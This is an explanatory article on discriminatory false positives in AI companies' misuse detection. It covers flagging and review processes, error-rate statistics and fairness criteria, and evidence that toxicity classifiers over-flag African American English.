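# Discriminatory false positives in AI threat and misuse detection

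## How AI services detect misuse and what happens to flagged users

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini scan what people write for signs of planned violence, terrorism, fraud, hate and other misuse. Schools and social networks use similar systems. All of these systems sometimes produce false positives, meaning they flag harmless messages or users as harmful. Gaggle, a program schools use to monitor what students write on school accounts, alerted an administrator when an American student wrote that they were "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs, according to Deepfake Watch, a publication of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

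Any system that reads millions of messages will make mistakes like this one. These mistakes are discriminatory when they affect some people more than others, and there is evidence that this happens with some detectors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) collects studies in which classifiers labelled African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety spoken mainly by Black Americans, as offensive up to twice as often as other English. (Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a firm that builds detection systems.) If an AI company's detector makes the same mistake, the company may decline to help the user, close the account or call the police. The outcome depends on a series of steps that companies describe in varying detail.

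### From message to flag

OpenAI's process for handling misuse is the best documented. *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI published on 28 April 2026, describes the process from the moment a user sends a message to a possible police report.

The first filter is ChatGPT itself. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering neutral questions, such as those from a history student. The model can therefore refuse a request without a separate system flagging it or anyone at the company learning of it.

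Other tools scan content and user behaviour. OpenAI lists among them blocklists, hash matching, classifiers and reasoning models, which fail in different ways. A blocklist is a list of forbidden terms. The program looks for a match and ignores the rest of the sentence, so a list containing "killed" would flag both a gamer who wrote "killed it last night" and someone confessing to a murder.

Hash matching turns a file into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of files already known to be illegal. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses it to find child sexual abuse images. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from hash matches. A user's dialect doesn't affect whether two fingerprints match, so hash matching has little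 relevance to discriminatory false positives.

A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category such as "threat". It usually produces a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A guard model is a separate AI model that labels an assistant's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The two categories now overlap. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) uses the word "classifiers" for Claude models that the company has prompted or fine-tuned to detect one type of violation each, several of which can run at once during a conversation. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, so in principle it can take account of context that a simpler classifier would miss. OpenAI does not explain how it uses reasoning models in its own detection.

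How often a detector flags harmless text can depend heavily on the threshold for a flag. Sabadin and colleagues tested a small guard model from 2025, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult in order to condemn it, or profanity used for emphasis. The model can label a text "Unsafe" or the milder "Controversial". When the researchers counted only "Unsafe" as a flag, the model flagged 40–50% of the harmless sentences in ten of eleven languages. When they also counted "Controversial", the same model flagged 78–85% of the same sentences in those ten languages. These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because the sentences were deliberately hard cases and the model was designed to judge requests to an assistant.

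Detection thresholds may also differ between users. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* mentions "enhanced safety filters", a more sensitive setting that the company may temporarily apply to users who repeatedly violate its policies. If false flags count as violations, a person whose ordinary way of writing triggers the detector would then face a stricter one. The document does not state whether staff first confirm the earlier violations, so outsiders cannot check whether this happens.

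### From flag to consequence

At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged accounts and conversations. They look at the message, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time because, OpenAI says, automated systems may pick up a signal of concern without capturing intent or nuance. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, pass it on for more detailed review, or find a violation. If they find a bannable offence, the company aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

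Staff investigate a limited number of cases in depth, using structured criteria to assess the level of risk. Some cases lead to a referral, which is a company's report of a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It keeps its referral criteria flexible for the sensible reason that a person planning violence may never spell out the target, the means and the timing in a chat. But this means a reviewer can recommend a referral without any of those details, which leaves more room for the decision to depend on the reviewer's impression of what sort of person the user is.

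OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated six days later, is less firm about human review. It says staff "may review" flagged content and OpenAI "may notify" the user of its reasons for acting. It also lists milder measures, such as warnings and limits on sharing particular content. Under this wording, an automated flag could lead to a warning or restriction without prior human review.

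Anthropic and Google describe similar systems, but Anthropic does more during a conversation. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's replies, to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer. If the classifier flags a harmless request, the user may get a worse reply and never know why. Anthropic's older, undated statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes rules and thresholds that trigger some actions automatically, and staff who audit the systems and decide edge cases.

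Neither of these Anthropic documents mentions the police, yet the company does report users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's software flagged a Florida woman's messages about shooting up a sheriff's office. An employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police, who arrested her. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, criticizes Anthropic for publishing no threshold for such a decision, not for reporting the threat. OpenAI's account gives users more guidance on this point, although its phrase "imminent and credible" is vague.

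Google's description stands out for its gradual penalties. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the company will notify users once it has confirmed a violation, and that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on their whole Google account as well as on its AI products. For developers who build on Google's Gemini models, *Abuse monitoring* describes steps that start with an email asking about the developer's purpose and end, for serious violations, with permanent closure. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to monitor for abuse, and its staff may confirm or correct the automated system's decisions. Google Cloud may also ask a business customer to explain flagged prompts before it suspends anything. Asking first does protect against misreading, but Google asks the developer or the business, which may not know what one of its own users meant. None of this material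 mentions reports to the police, but given Anthropic's example, that is weak evidence that Google makes none.

### The two kinds of error and what they cost

A detector can be right or wrong in two ways each:

| | The detector flags the message | The detector does not flag it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The message is harmful** | True positive: a real plan for an attack reaches a reviewer | False negative: an adult's friendly request that a child keep their chats secret goes unnoticed |
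| **The message is harmless** | False positive: a complaint about running in Crocs alerts an administrator | True negative: a request for a soup recipe goes through |

Lowering the threshold flags more messages, both harmful and harmless, and raising it flags fewer of both. Only a better detector reduces false positives and missed harmful messages at the same time, and sometimes the text alone does not contain enough information to tell the two kinds of message apart. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is sinister from an unknown adult but innocent from an older brother planning a surprise present.

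Looking at only one kind of error can be very misleading. In the same researchers' tests, a simple keyword list flagged 53% of the harmless English sentences and only 4% of the harmless Arabic ones. The Arabic rate was low because the list matched hardly anything in Arabic, and it also missed every Arabic example of hate expressed without slurs or insults. A miss can also occur after a correct flag, as with the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose chats OpenAI's system had flagged for human review months before the shooting of February 2026.

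Whether a flag is an error also depends on what the detector is for. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. When asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans, and Gaggle flagged it. The flag was arguably correct as a detection of hateful language, but it was a false positive for a threat if her mother is right that the context showed no intent. The school and the police treated the joke as a threat.

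The harm from a false positive rises steeply from refusal to warning to ban. A refusal denies the user an answer and is perhaps demeaning. The user can rephrase or go to another service, though none of the three companies describes a way to appeal a refusal. A warning does little harm by itself but may count against the user later, since OpenAI considers past violations when it decides on a penalty. A ban takes away a tool the user may need for work, and at Google it can extend to other services.

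Banned users can at least appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, and fewer than four bans in a thousand were reversed. Neither ratio measures the share of bans that were wrong, because the total includes bans for breaches of the terms of service and for use from unsupported countries, and many wrongly banned people will not have appealed.

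A referral to the police is the one outcome that the company cannot reverse. The girl in Tennessee was arrested before the morning was over. According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the program as intended, which was to step in before a problem reached the police. He has a point, because the software only raised the alarm. But Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, and such a rule leaves little opportunity to catch a false alarm before it reaches the police.

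In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials deemed almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. The program's precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, was therefore a little over a third by the district's judgement.

### Text by a group, about a group and in a group's language

Discussions of biased detectors often conflate text written by members of a group, text about a group, and text in a language associated with a group. A Black teenager's description of a basketball game in African American English is written by a member of a group but may not mention any group. A Danish atheist's essay on the history of Islam is about a group its author does not belong to. A dinner invitation in Arabic is in a language that Muslims, Christians and non-believers all use. A Muslim student's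 question in Arabic about the Quran fits all three categories, so if a detector wrongly flagged it, the flag alone would not show which feature was the cause.

False positives arise differently for dialects, topics and languages. With a dialect, the detector may treat grammar or everyday vocabulary as a sign of aggression. With a topic, the name of a group can become the signal because abusive texts mention it so often. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, words such as "gay" and "black" produced both the keyword list's false positives and most of the implicit hate it caught. With a language, scores may be higher or lower overall than in other languages. One open toxicity classifier gave harmless test sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, which is not among its listed training languages. A company that applied a threshold of 0.5 to both would flag typical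 harmless sentences in Portuguese but not in French, without having decided to treat the two groups of speakers differently.

Evidence about how a detector treats a topic, a language or a group of users does not carry over to the other two. A detector that handles the word "Muslim" correctly may still misclassify Arabic text. An experiment that swaps one religion's name for another's measures how the detector treats a topic, regardless of who the writer is. To show that Muslim users are falsely flagged more often, a researcher would need information about the users.

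Most published research on unequal flagging concerns toxicity and hate speech, largely on social media, where researchers can collect posts and have people label them. There is much less evidence on threat detectors inside AI assistants. Sabadin and colleagues looked for tests for grooming, coercion and scams that compare harmful messages with harmless look-alikes, or compare languages, and found none. Anthropic checks whether mentions of gender, race or religion bias Claude's answers, but does not describe a similar check on the classifiers that flag users. OpenAI's and Google's accounts of their monitoring contain no error rates for any group. Lurye found that makers of school software also keep their false-alert rates private, and the Lawrence figures are available only because the district tracked its own alerts and the Associated Press requested the data.

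How far the hate-speech findings apply to threat detection can therefore only be inferred. They may apply because both kinds of detector have to infer intent from wording, and a model that has learned to associate a dialect with hostility could easily associate it with threats. They may apply less because a threat detector may process a whole conversation, while a toxicity classifier scores a single post, and because a trained person at OpenAI is supposed to review a case before anyone loses an account. The findings seem more applicable to automated refusals, which no person reviews, than to bans and referrals.

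## How unequal error rates are measured

The school district in Lawrence could estimate Gaggle's precision because it tracked the outcome of each alert. To estimate how likely Gaggle was to flag a harmless student, it would also have needed to count the harmless students Gaggle did not flag. Much of the argument about biased detectors comes from people using one of these measures when they need the other.

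### The basic rates

A hypothetical AI service has 900,000 users in group A and 100,000 in group B. In each group, 1 user in 10,000 is a real threat. The service's detector catches 90% of the real threats in both groups, but it flags 0.1% of the harmless users in group A and 0.2% in group B.

| | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real threats | | 90 | 10 |
| True flags | | 81 | 9 |
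| False flags | | about 900 | about 200 |
| Base rate | real threats ÷ all users | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Detection rate | true flags ÷ real threats | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | false flags ÷ harmless users | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Precision | true flags ÷ all flags | about 8% | about 4% |
| Flag rate | all flags ÷ all users | 0.11% | 0.21% |

Group B makes up 10% of the users and receives 18% of the false flags. Precision is low in both groups because there are almost 10,000 harmless users for each dangerous one. Even a small false positive rate therefore produces far more false flags than true ones.

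Writers sometimes define these terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate as the share of people predicted to have a trait who do not have it. That share equals 1 minus precision, and would be 92% for group A and 96% for group B. The table uses the usual statistical definition, which measures a harmless user's risk of being flagged.

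It also matters whether researchers count users or messages. If its errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless messages would flag about 1% of harmless users who send 100 messages each, and almost 10% of those who send 1,000. (The errors probably aren't independent, since a person's ordinary way of writing may trigger the detector repeatedly.) A group whose members send more messages can therefore have a higher false positive rate per user than other groups, even if its rate per message is the same.

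The flag rate is the easiest figure to obtain, because nobody has to judge which flags were right. But it mixes true and false flags. If p is the base rate, TPR the detection rate (short for "true positive rate") and FPR the false positive rate, then

flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose a spam detector catches 90% of spammers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, regardless of group. If 1% of one group and 5% of another send spam, the detector flags 1.9% of the first group and 5.5% of the second. The second group's flag rate is nearly three times the first's, although non-spammers in both groups are equally likely to be flagged.

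When threats are rare, a gap in flag rates is harder to attribute to users' behaviour. In the table, group B's flag rate is almost twice group A's. If behaviour alone explained that gap, and the detector had a false positive rate of 0.1% in both groups, group B would have about 12 real threats per 10,000 users, twelve times as many as group A.

### How the threshold changes the gap

Suppose the detector scores each harmless message, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The spread is the same in both groups, but group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. Thresholds in the table are in standard deviations above group A's average.

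| Threshold | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | Ratio | Extra false flags in group B per 100,000 harmless messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.0 | about 2,200 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.35% | 2.6 | about 210 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes more than 90% of the false flags in both groups but widens the ratio between them. A bell curve falls away proportionally faster further from its center, so the same 0.3 gap between the groups has a larger effect on the ratio at the higher threshold. If a company announced that it had cut false flags in group B by 92% and a critic replied that the relative disparity had grown, both would be right. Group B's harmless users are clearly better off, so a report that gives only the ratio is misleading, as is one that omits it.

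The same thing happened with COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation of data from one Florida county, the program gave a medium or high score to 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend within two years and to 23% of the white ones. When the journalists counted only high scores as flags, the black defendants who did not reoffend were about three times as likely to be flagged as the white ones, rather than about twice as likely.

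### Why the rates cannot all be equal

COMPAS set off a long dispute about fairness, and a piece of simple algebra explains why nobody could settle it by improving the program a little. In a group of N people, a detector correctly flags N × p × TPR of them and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. Statisticians call precision the positive predictive value, or PPV. For every true flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so a precision of 25% means three false flags for each true one. Therefore

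N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to analyse COMPAS:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This is bookkeeping, and it holds for any detector that flags anyone correctly, including a human one. To see what follows from it, give group B a base rate of 2 in 10,000 and leave group A's at 1 in 10,000. The term p/(1 − p) is now twice as large for group B, so at least one of the other terms has to differ as well:

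| What the company keeps equal | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision (8.3%) and detection (90%) | False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Detection (90%) and false positive rate (0.1%) | Precision | 8.3% | 15.3% |
| Precision (8.3%) and false positive rate (0.1%) | Detection | 90% | 45% |

Only a detector that made no false flags at all could avoid the choice.

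*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about scores, before any threshold turns them into flags. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that about 70% of the people in each group who score 70% are in fact harmful. The second is that harmless people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that harmful people do too. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

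However, a difference in base rates does not justify every disparity, whatever its size. In the original example, the base rates were equal, so they cannot justify any of the disparity. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, as measured by new arrests. The false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Applying the identity to ProPublica's counts splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 from a higher detection rate among black defendants, and 0.85 from slightly higher precision among them. The base rates alone would have produced a noticeably smaller gap, with a ratio of 1.63.

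### The dispute over which rate to equalise

ProPublica thought the unequal false positive rates showed bias. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, with a precision of 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Both had their figures right but disagreed about which figure matters for fairness.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that false positive rates have no direct bearing on fairness. Long imagines organisers of a caving trip who must exclude anyone over six feet tall but know only the length of people's strides. A given stride length indicates the same chance of being too tall in men and women. More men than women are tall, so the organisers wrongly exclude more men, out of a smaller number who are short enough to go. The false positive rate, which is the share of people short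 enough to go who are excluded, is 50% for men and 20% for women in Long's example. To equalise those rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall. Equalising the rates for defendants of different races would likewise mean detaining one person and releasing another with the same risk because of their race.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) calculated how a court could equalise false positive rates in the Florida data. If the court detained everyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending, the least harmful way would be to change the threshold to 17% for one racial group and 31% for the other. They also found a perverse way, which is to make the risk estimates for black defendants barely better than guesswork, because the program would then place fewer of them above the threshold.

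Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that false positive rates can differ under a perfectly fair procedure even when base rates are equal. His argument uses people with biased coins. In a simplified version, half the coins in one room land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, while in a second room half land heads 60% of the time and half 40%. A predictor who knows every coin's bias predicts heads whenever heads is more likely. Half of all tosses land heads in both rooms, and the predictor uses the same rule in each, but the false positive rate, the share of tails wrongly predicted as heads, is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Hedden concludes that, of eleven statistical criteria, only calibration may be necessary for fairness.

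These arguments show that unequal false positive rates do not prove unfairness, but a calibrated detector can still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants, so it scores people only by postcode and ignores their individual finances. Its scores could be perfectly calibrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hellman's more cautious position that an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness but does not establish it. In the two-group example, the detector makes 100 false flags for every missed threat in group A and 200 in group B. Because the groups have equal base rates, this difference would be a good reason to investigate.

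The choice of error rate also depends on the purpose of the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a mistake means locking up someone who would not have offended. By that reasoning, the false positive rate is the right starting point for refusals, bans and police referrals, because harmless users are the ones harmed by the mistakes. Precision is more useful to a reviewer deciding how far to trust a flag.

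The philosophical dispute may matter less for AI services than it did for COMPAS, because it concerns predictions that are equally well founded for both groups. A detector that gives "She at the library studying" a higher threat score than "She is at the library studying" is making an error, since the two sentences mean the same thing. If it does so regularly, the same score indicates a different likelihood of a threat for different groups. That violates calibration, the standard Long and Hedden take most seriously.

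### Matched comparisons and natural samples

A matched comparison can expose such misreadings because it changes only the group signal in a text, so both versions are equally harmless. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used this method to test filters that screen requests to image generators. A language model rewrote 2,400 harmless image descriptions from standard American English into five other varieties of English, including African American English. One open-source filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 374 of the standard versions (15.6%) and 777 of the African American English versions (32.4%), a gap that a difference in base rates cannot explain.

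A rewrite might change more than the dialect, so the researchers ran two checks. They had another model translate the dialect versions back and confirmed that neither the meaning nor the toxicity had shifted much. They also added random typos to the standard versions until, by a numerical measure of similarity, these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The typos did not have the same effect, which suggests that the filter was reacting to the dialect and not just to unfamiliar text. To test for statistical significance, they used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where the filter gave both versions the same result. If dialect made no difference, the filter should have flagged only the dialect version in about half of the remaining pairs and only the standard version in the other half.

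This method's weakness is that it tests artificial text. One of the AAE prompts begins "Black an' white photo" and has light coming through "da window", which few people would type when asking for a picture. A matched comparison can show that dialect causes false flags, but not how many false flags real speakers receive.

To measure how error rates differ in real use, researchers need a sample of what people actually wrote. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a widely used toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard English. The AAE tweets had the higher false positive rate at every threshold except the extremes. But the two sets of tweets may also differ in topic, mood and swearing, so dialect may not be the only cause of the gap. Such differences can account for most of a gap. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026)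 found that apparent gaps in false positives between groups named in hate-speech tests largely vanished in comparisons of identical sentences.

The false positive rate is calculated only from harmless cases, so a natural sample can be used to measure it even without a realistic mix of harmful and harmless cases. Precision depends on that mix. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing error had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, which distorted precision but had little effect on the false positive rate. Platforms usually publish precision, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), but that figure cannot by itself be used to work out how many harmless users a detector flags.

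### Who decides what is harmless, and who is in which group

Every false positive rate depends on someone's judgement of which texts are harmless. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but some surely weren't. If truly abusive tweets were more common in one set, the assumption would distort the comparison.

Biased labels can also hide a disparity. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examined a popular collection of tweets in which people had labelled 98% of the African American English (AAE) examples as toxic. Only 2.5% of the 502 AAE tweets set aside for testing were labelled harmless, so the false positive rate for AAE was based on about a dozen tweets, and one more mistake would have raised it by about eight percentage points. If labellers mistook harmless AAE for abuse and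 a classifier learned to do the same, its false flags would count as correct. Halevy and colleagues therefore also compared flag rates, which do not depend on the labels but cannot separate bias from real differences in behaviour.

Developers of guard models disagree about how much labelling errors distort false positive rates. *GLiGuard* (2026) argues that many of its model's apparent false positives were defensible flags, and that its true rate is therefore lower than the benchmarks indicate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that on its English benchmark only 3% of apparent false positives came from wrong labels, while 77% of apparent misses were harmless texts that the benchmark had labelled harmful. Developers have an interest in blaming the labels, so checks by independent labellers who know the relevant dialect or language would be more convincing.

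Researchers who use natural samples often have to guess who belongs to which group too. Ghimire used a model that estimates the probability that a tweet is in AAE, and required at least 80%. Halevy and colleagues used the same model but accepted 60% to have enough tweets, and found similar patterns at 80%. Some of the model's estimates are doubtful. It gave the tweet "Smh", a common abbreviation of "shaking my head", a 90% probability of being AAE. Random mistakes in assigning groups make a disparity look smaller. If a fifth of the texts assigned to group B really came from group A, true false positive rates of 0.1% for A and 0.2% for B would appear as 0.1% and 0.18%. Mistakes that are not random can exaggerate the disparity, for example if swearing raises both the dialect model's estimate for AAE and the detector's score for abuse. Even a perfect dialect model would not identify race, since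 not all Black Americans speak AAE and some other people do.

### How many harmless cases a test needs

Rare errors require large samples. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, using the conventional 5% level of statistical significance. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of harmless messages they need from each group:

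n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

The number 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) provides formulas for several kinds of disparity and advises treating such results as rough approximations. The required sample grows as errors become rarer. Detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% takes about 200 messages per group, while detecting one from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 235,000.

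Matched comparisons can need fewer texts, because each text serves as its own control. About 8,000 pairs would be enough to detect a doubling of the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% in the best case, where the detector flags the dialect version of every text it flags in standard English.

When threats are rare, reviewers don't need to label most of the 23,500 messages sampled from each group. If only 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, nearly all the unflagged messages are harmless, and treating all of them as harmless barely affects the result. Reviewers would need to read only the flagged messages, about 75 in this example. A company whose staff already review flags, as OpenAI's do, therefore has most of the necessary data, though it may not know which users belong to which group.

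*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group with only a few cases may never yield conclusive evidence of bias, no matter how large the observed disparity is. For example, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.2% would wrongly flag an average of one message in a sample of 500 harmless messages from speakers of a minority language, and it would flag none in more than a third of such samples.

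## Dialect and the people who label training data

People who label training data can misread a dialect they do not speak, and a classifier trained on their labels may repeat the mistake with every new speaker. This is the best-known explanation for discriminatory false positives, and most of the evidence for it comes from tweets in African American English (AAE).

In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him", so "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". A labeller who doesn't know this may read the sentence as an insult and mark it as offensive. If many labellers do so, "ass" and other words common in AAE appear more often in the texts marked offensive than in the rest. A classifier trained on those labels learns to treat these words as evidence of offensiveness, and it flags new messages that contain them. Sap, Card and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate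 Speech Detection* (2019) that Perspective, a toxicity detector from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

A classifier can learn this bias even if labellers make the mistake only some of the time. Suppose they mark 30% of tweets containing "finna" (AAE for "about to") as offensive and 10% of other tweets, though all the tweets are harmless. A classifier that looked only at this word would estimate the odds of a tweet being offensive as almost four times as high when the word appears.

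Data collection can produce the same correlation without any labelling mistakes. Abuse is rare, so researchers often gather tweets by searching for slurs and insults. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber explain in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) that AAE speakers on Twitter used some of these search terms especially often, which left one popular dataset with too much AAE. A classifier's training data then contains many AAE tweets with slurs and few about everyday topics such as homework or dinner, an imbalance that better labelling alone would not fix.

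### What the first studies found

Sap and colleagues looked for the correlation in two widely used collections of tweets. In the Davidson dataset, at least three crowdworkers had labelled each of 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the Founta dataset, five crowdworkers had labelled each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

The researchers found the AAE tweets with the same dialect model that Ghimire used. Blodgett and colleagues built it in 2016 from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The model learned which words are typical of areas with many Black residents and which of mostly white areas, whose English the researchers call "white-aligned".

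The more a tweet looked like AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the Davidson dataset (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match) or "abusive" in the Founta dataset (0.35). The correlation with hate speech labels was much weaker, slightly below zero in the Davidson dataset and 0.14 in the Founta dataset. The labellers seem to have associated AAE with rudeness much more than with hatred.

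The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and counted how often it applied a label that the crowdworkers had not:

| Training data | Label applied in error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson dataset | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson dataset | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta dataset | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta dataset | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

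Overall accuracy did not reveal this problem. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset had an accuracy of 94% on AAE tweets and 88% on white-aligned ones, probably because crowdworkers had marked most of the AAE tweets as offensive and the classifier's output matched their labels. The classifier trained on the Founta dataset did not flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that crowdworkers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with only 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

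The 46.3% figure is less reliable than the 26.0%. Crowdworkers had marked 83% of the Davidson dataset as offensive or hateful, so there can't have been many harmless AAE tweets to test on. The rate also seems to include hate speech that the classifier labeled offensive, which is not really a false positive. The Founta dataset, which produced the 26.0% figure, contains almost 54,000 harmless tweets and still shows a nearly sixfold gap.

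Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in five datasets, with the largest disparity in the one Davidson had helped build. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset and ran it on tweets by people who consistently wrote in either AAE or white-aligned English. The classifier trained on Davidson's dataset labelled 17.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive and 4.9% as hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of the white-aligned tweets. Across the five datasets, AAE tweets had the higher rate for nine of eleven negative labels. The two exceptions were labels for racism, which the classifiers rarely assigned. These rates count all flagged tweets, including any that really were abusive.

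### Whether the labellers are wrong

A correlation between AAE and the label "offensive" doesn't prove that the labellers made mistakes. To find out whether knowledge of the dialect would change the labels, Sap and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets. A second group also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw a note on the author's likely race. The researchers then compared the answers for the AAE tweets:

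| Share answering "yes" | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. But the experiment has a serious weakness, because the instructions for the second and third groups said that certain words, such as those ending in "-ass", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The researchers acknowledge that workers may have been following that hint or trying not to seem prejudiced. So the experiment shows that labels depend on what labellers know about the author, but not which labels are right.

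If the labels are wrong, the measured false positive rates are probably too low, because a classifier's false flags count as correct when the crowdworkers made the same mistake. For example, if crowdworkers wrongly mark 300 of 1,000 harmless AAE tweets as offensive, and a classifier flags 280 of those 300 and 70 of the other 700, its measured false positive rate is 10%, but its true rate is 35%.

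Little evidence supports a popular version of this theory, which blames white or prejudiced labellers. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were in AAE and contained no swear words. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these five. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so these beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. The same beliefs were much more strongly linked to finding anti-Black posts less offensive, and explained about a quarter of the variation in those ratings.

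In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained swearing or slurs. Conservative participants rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did. The difference was largest for posts containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", which many Black speakers use among themselves in a friendly or neutral way.

Expertise in racism or sexism doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues examined, but the classifier trained on it still labelled AAE tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

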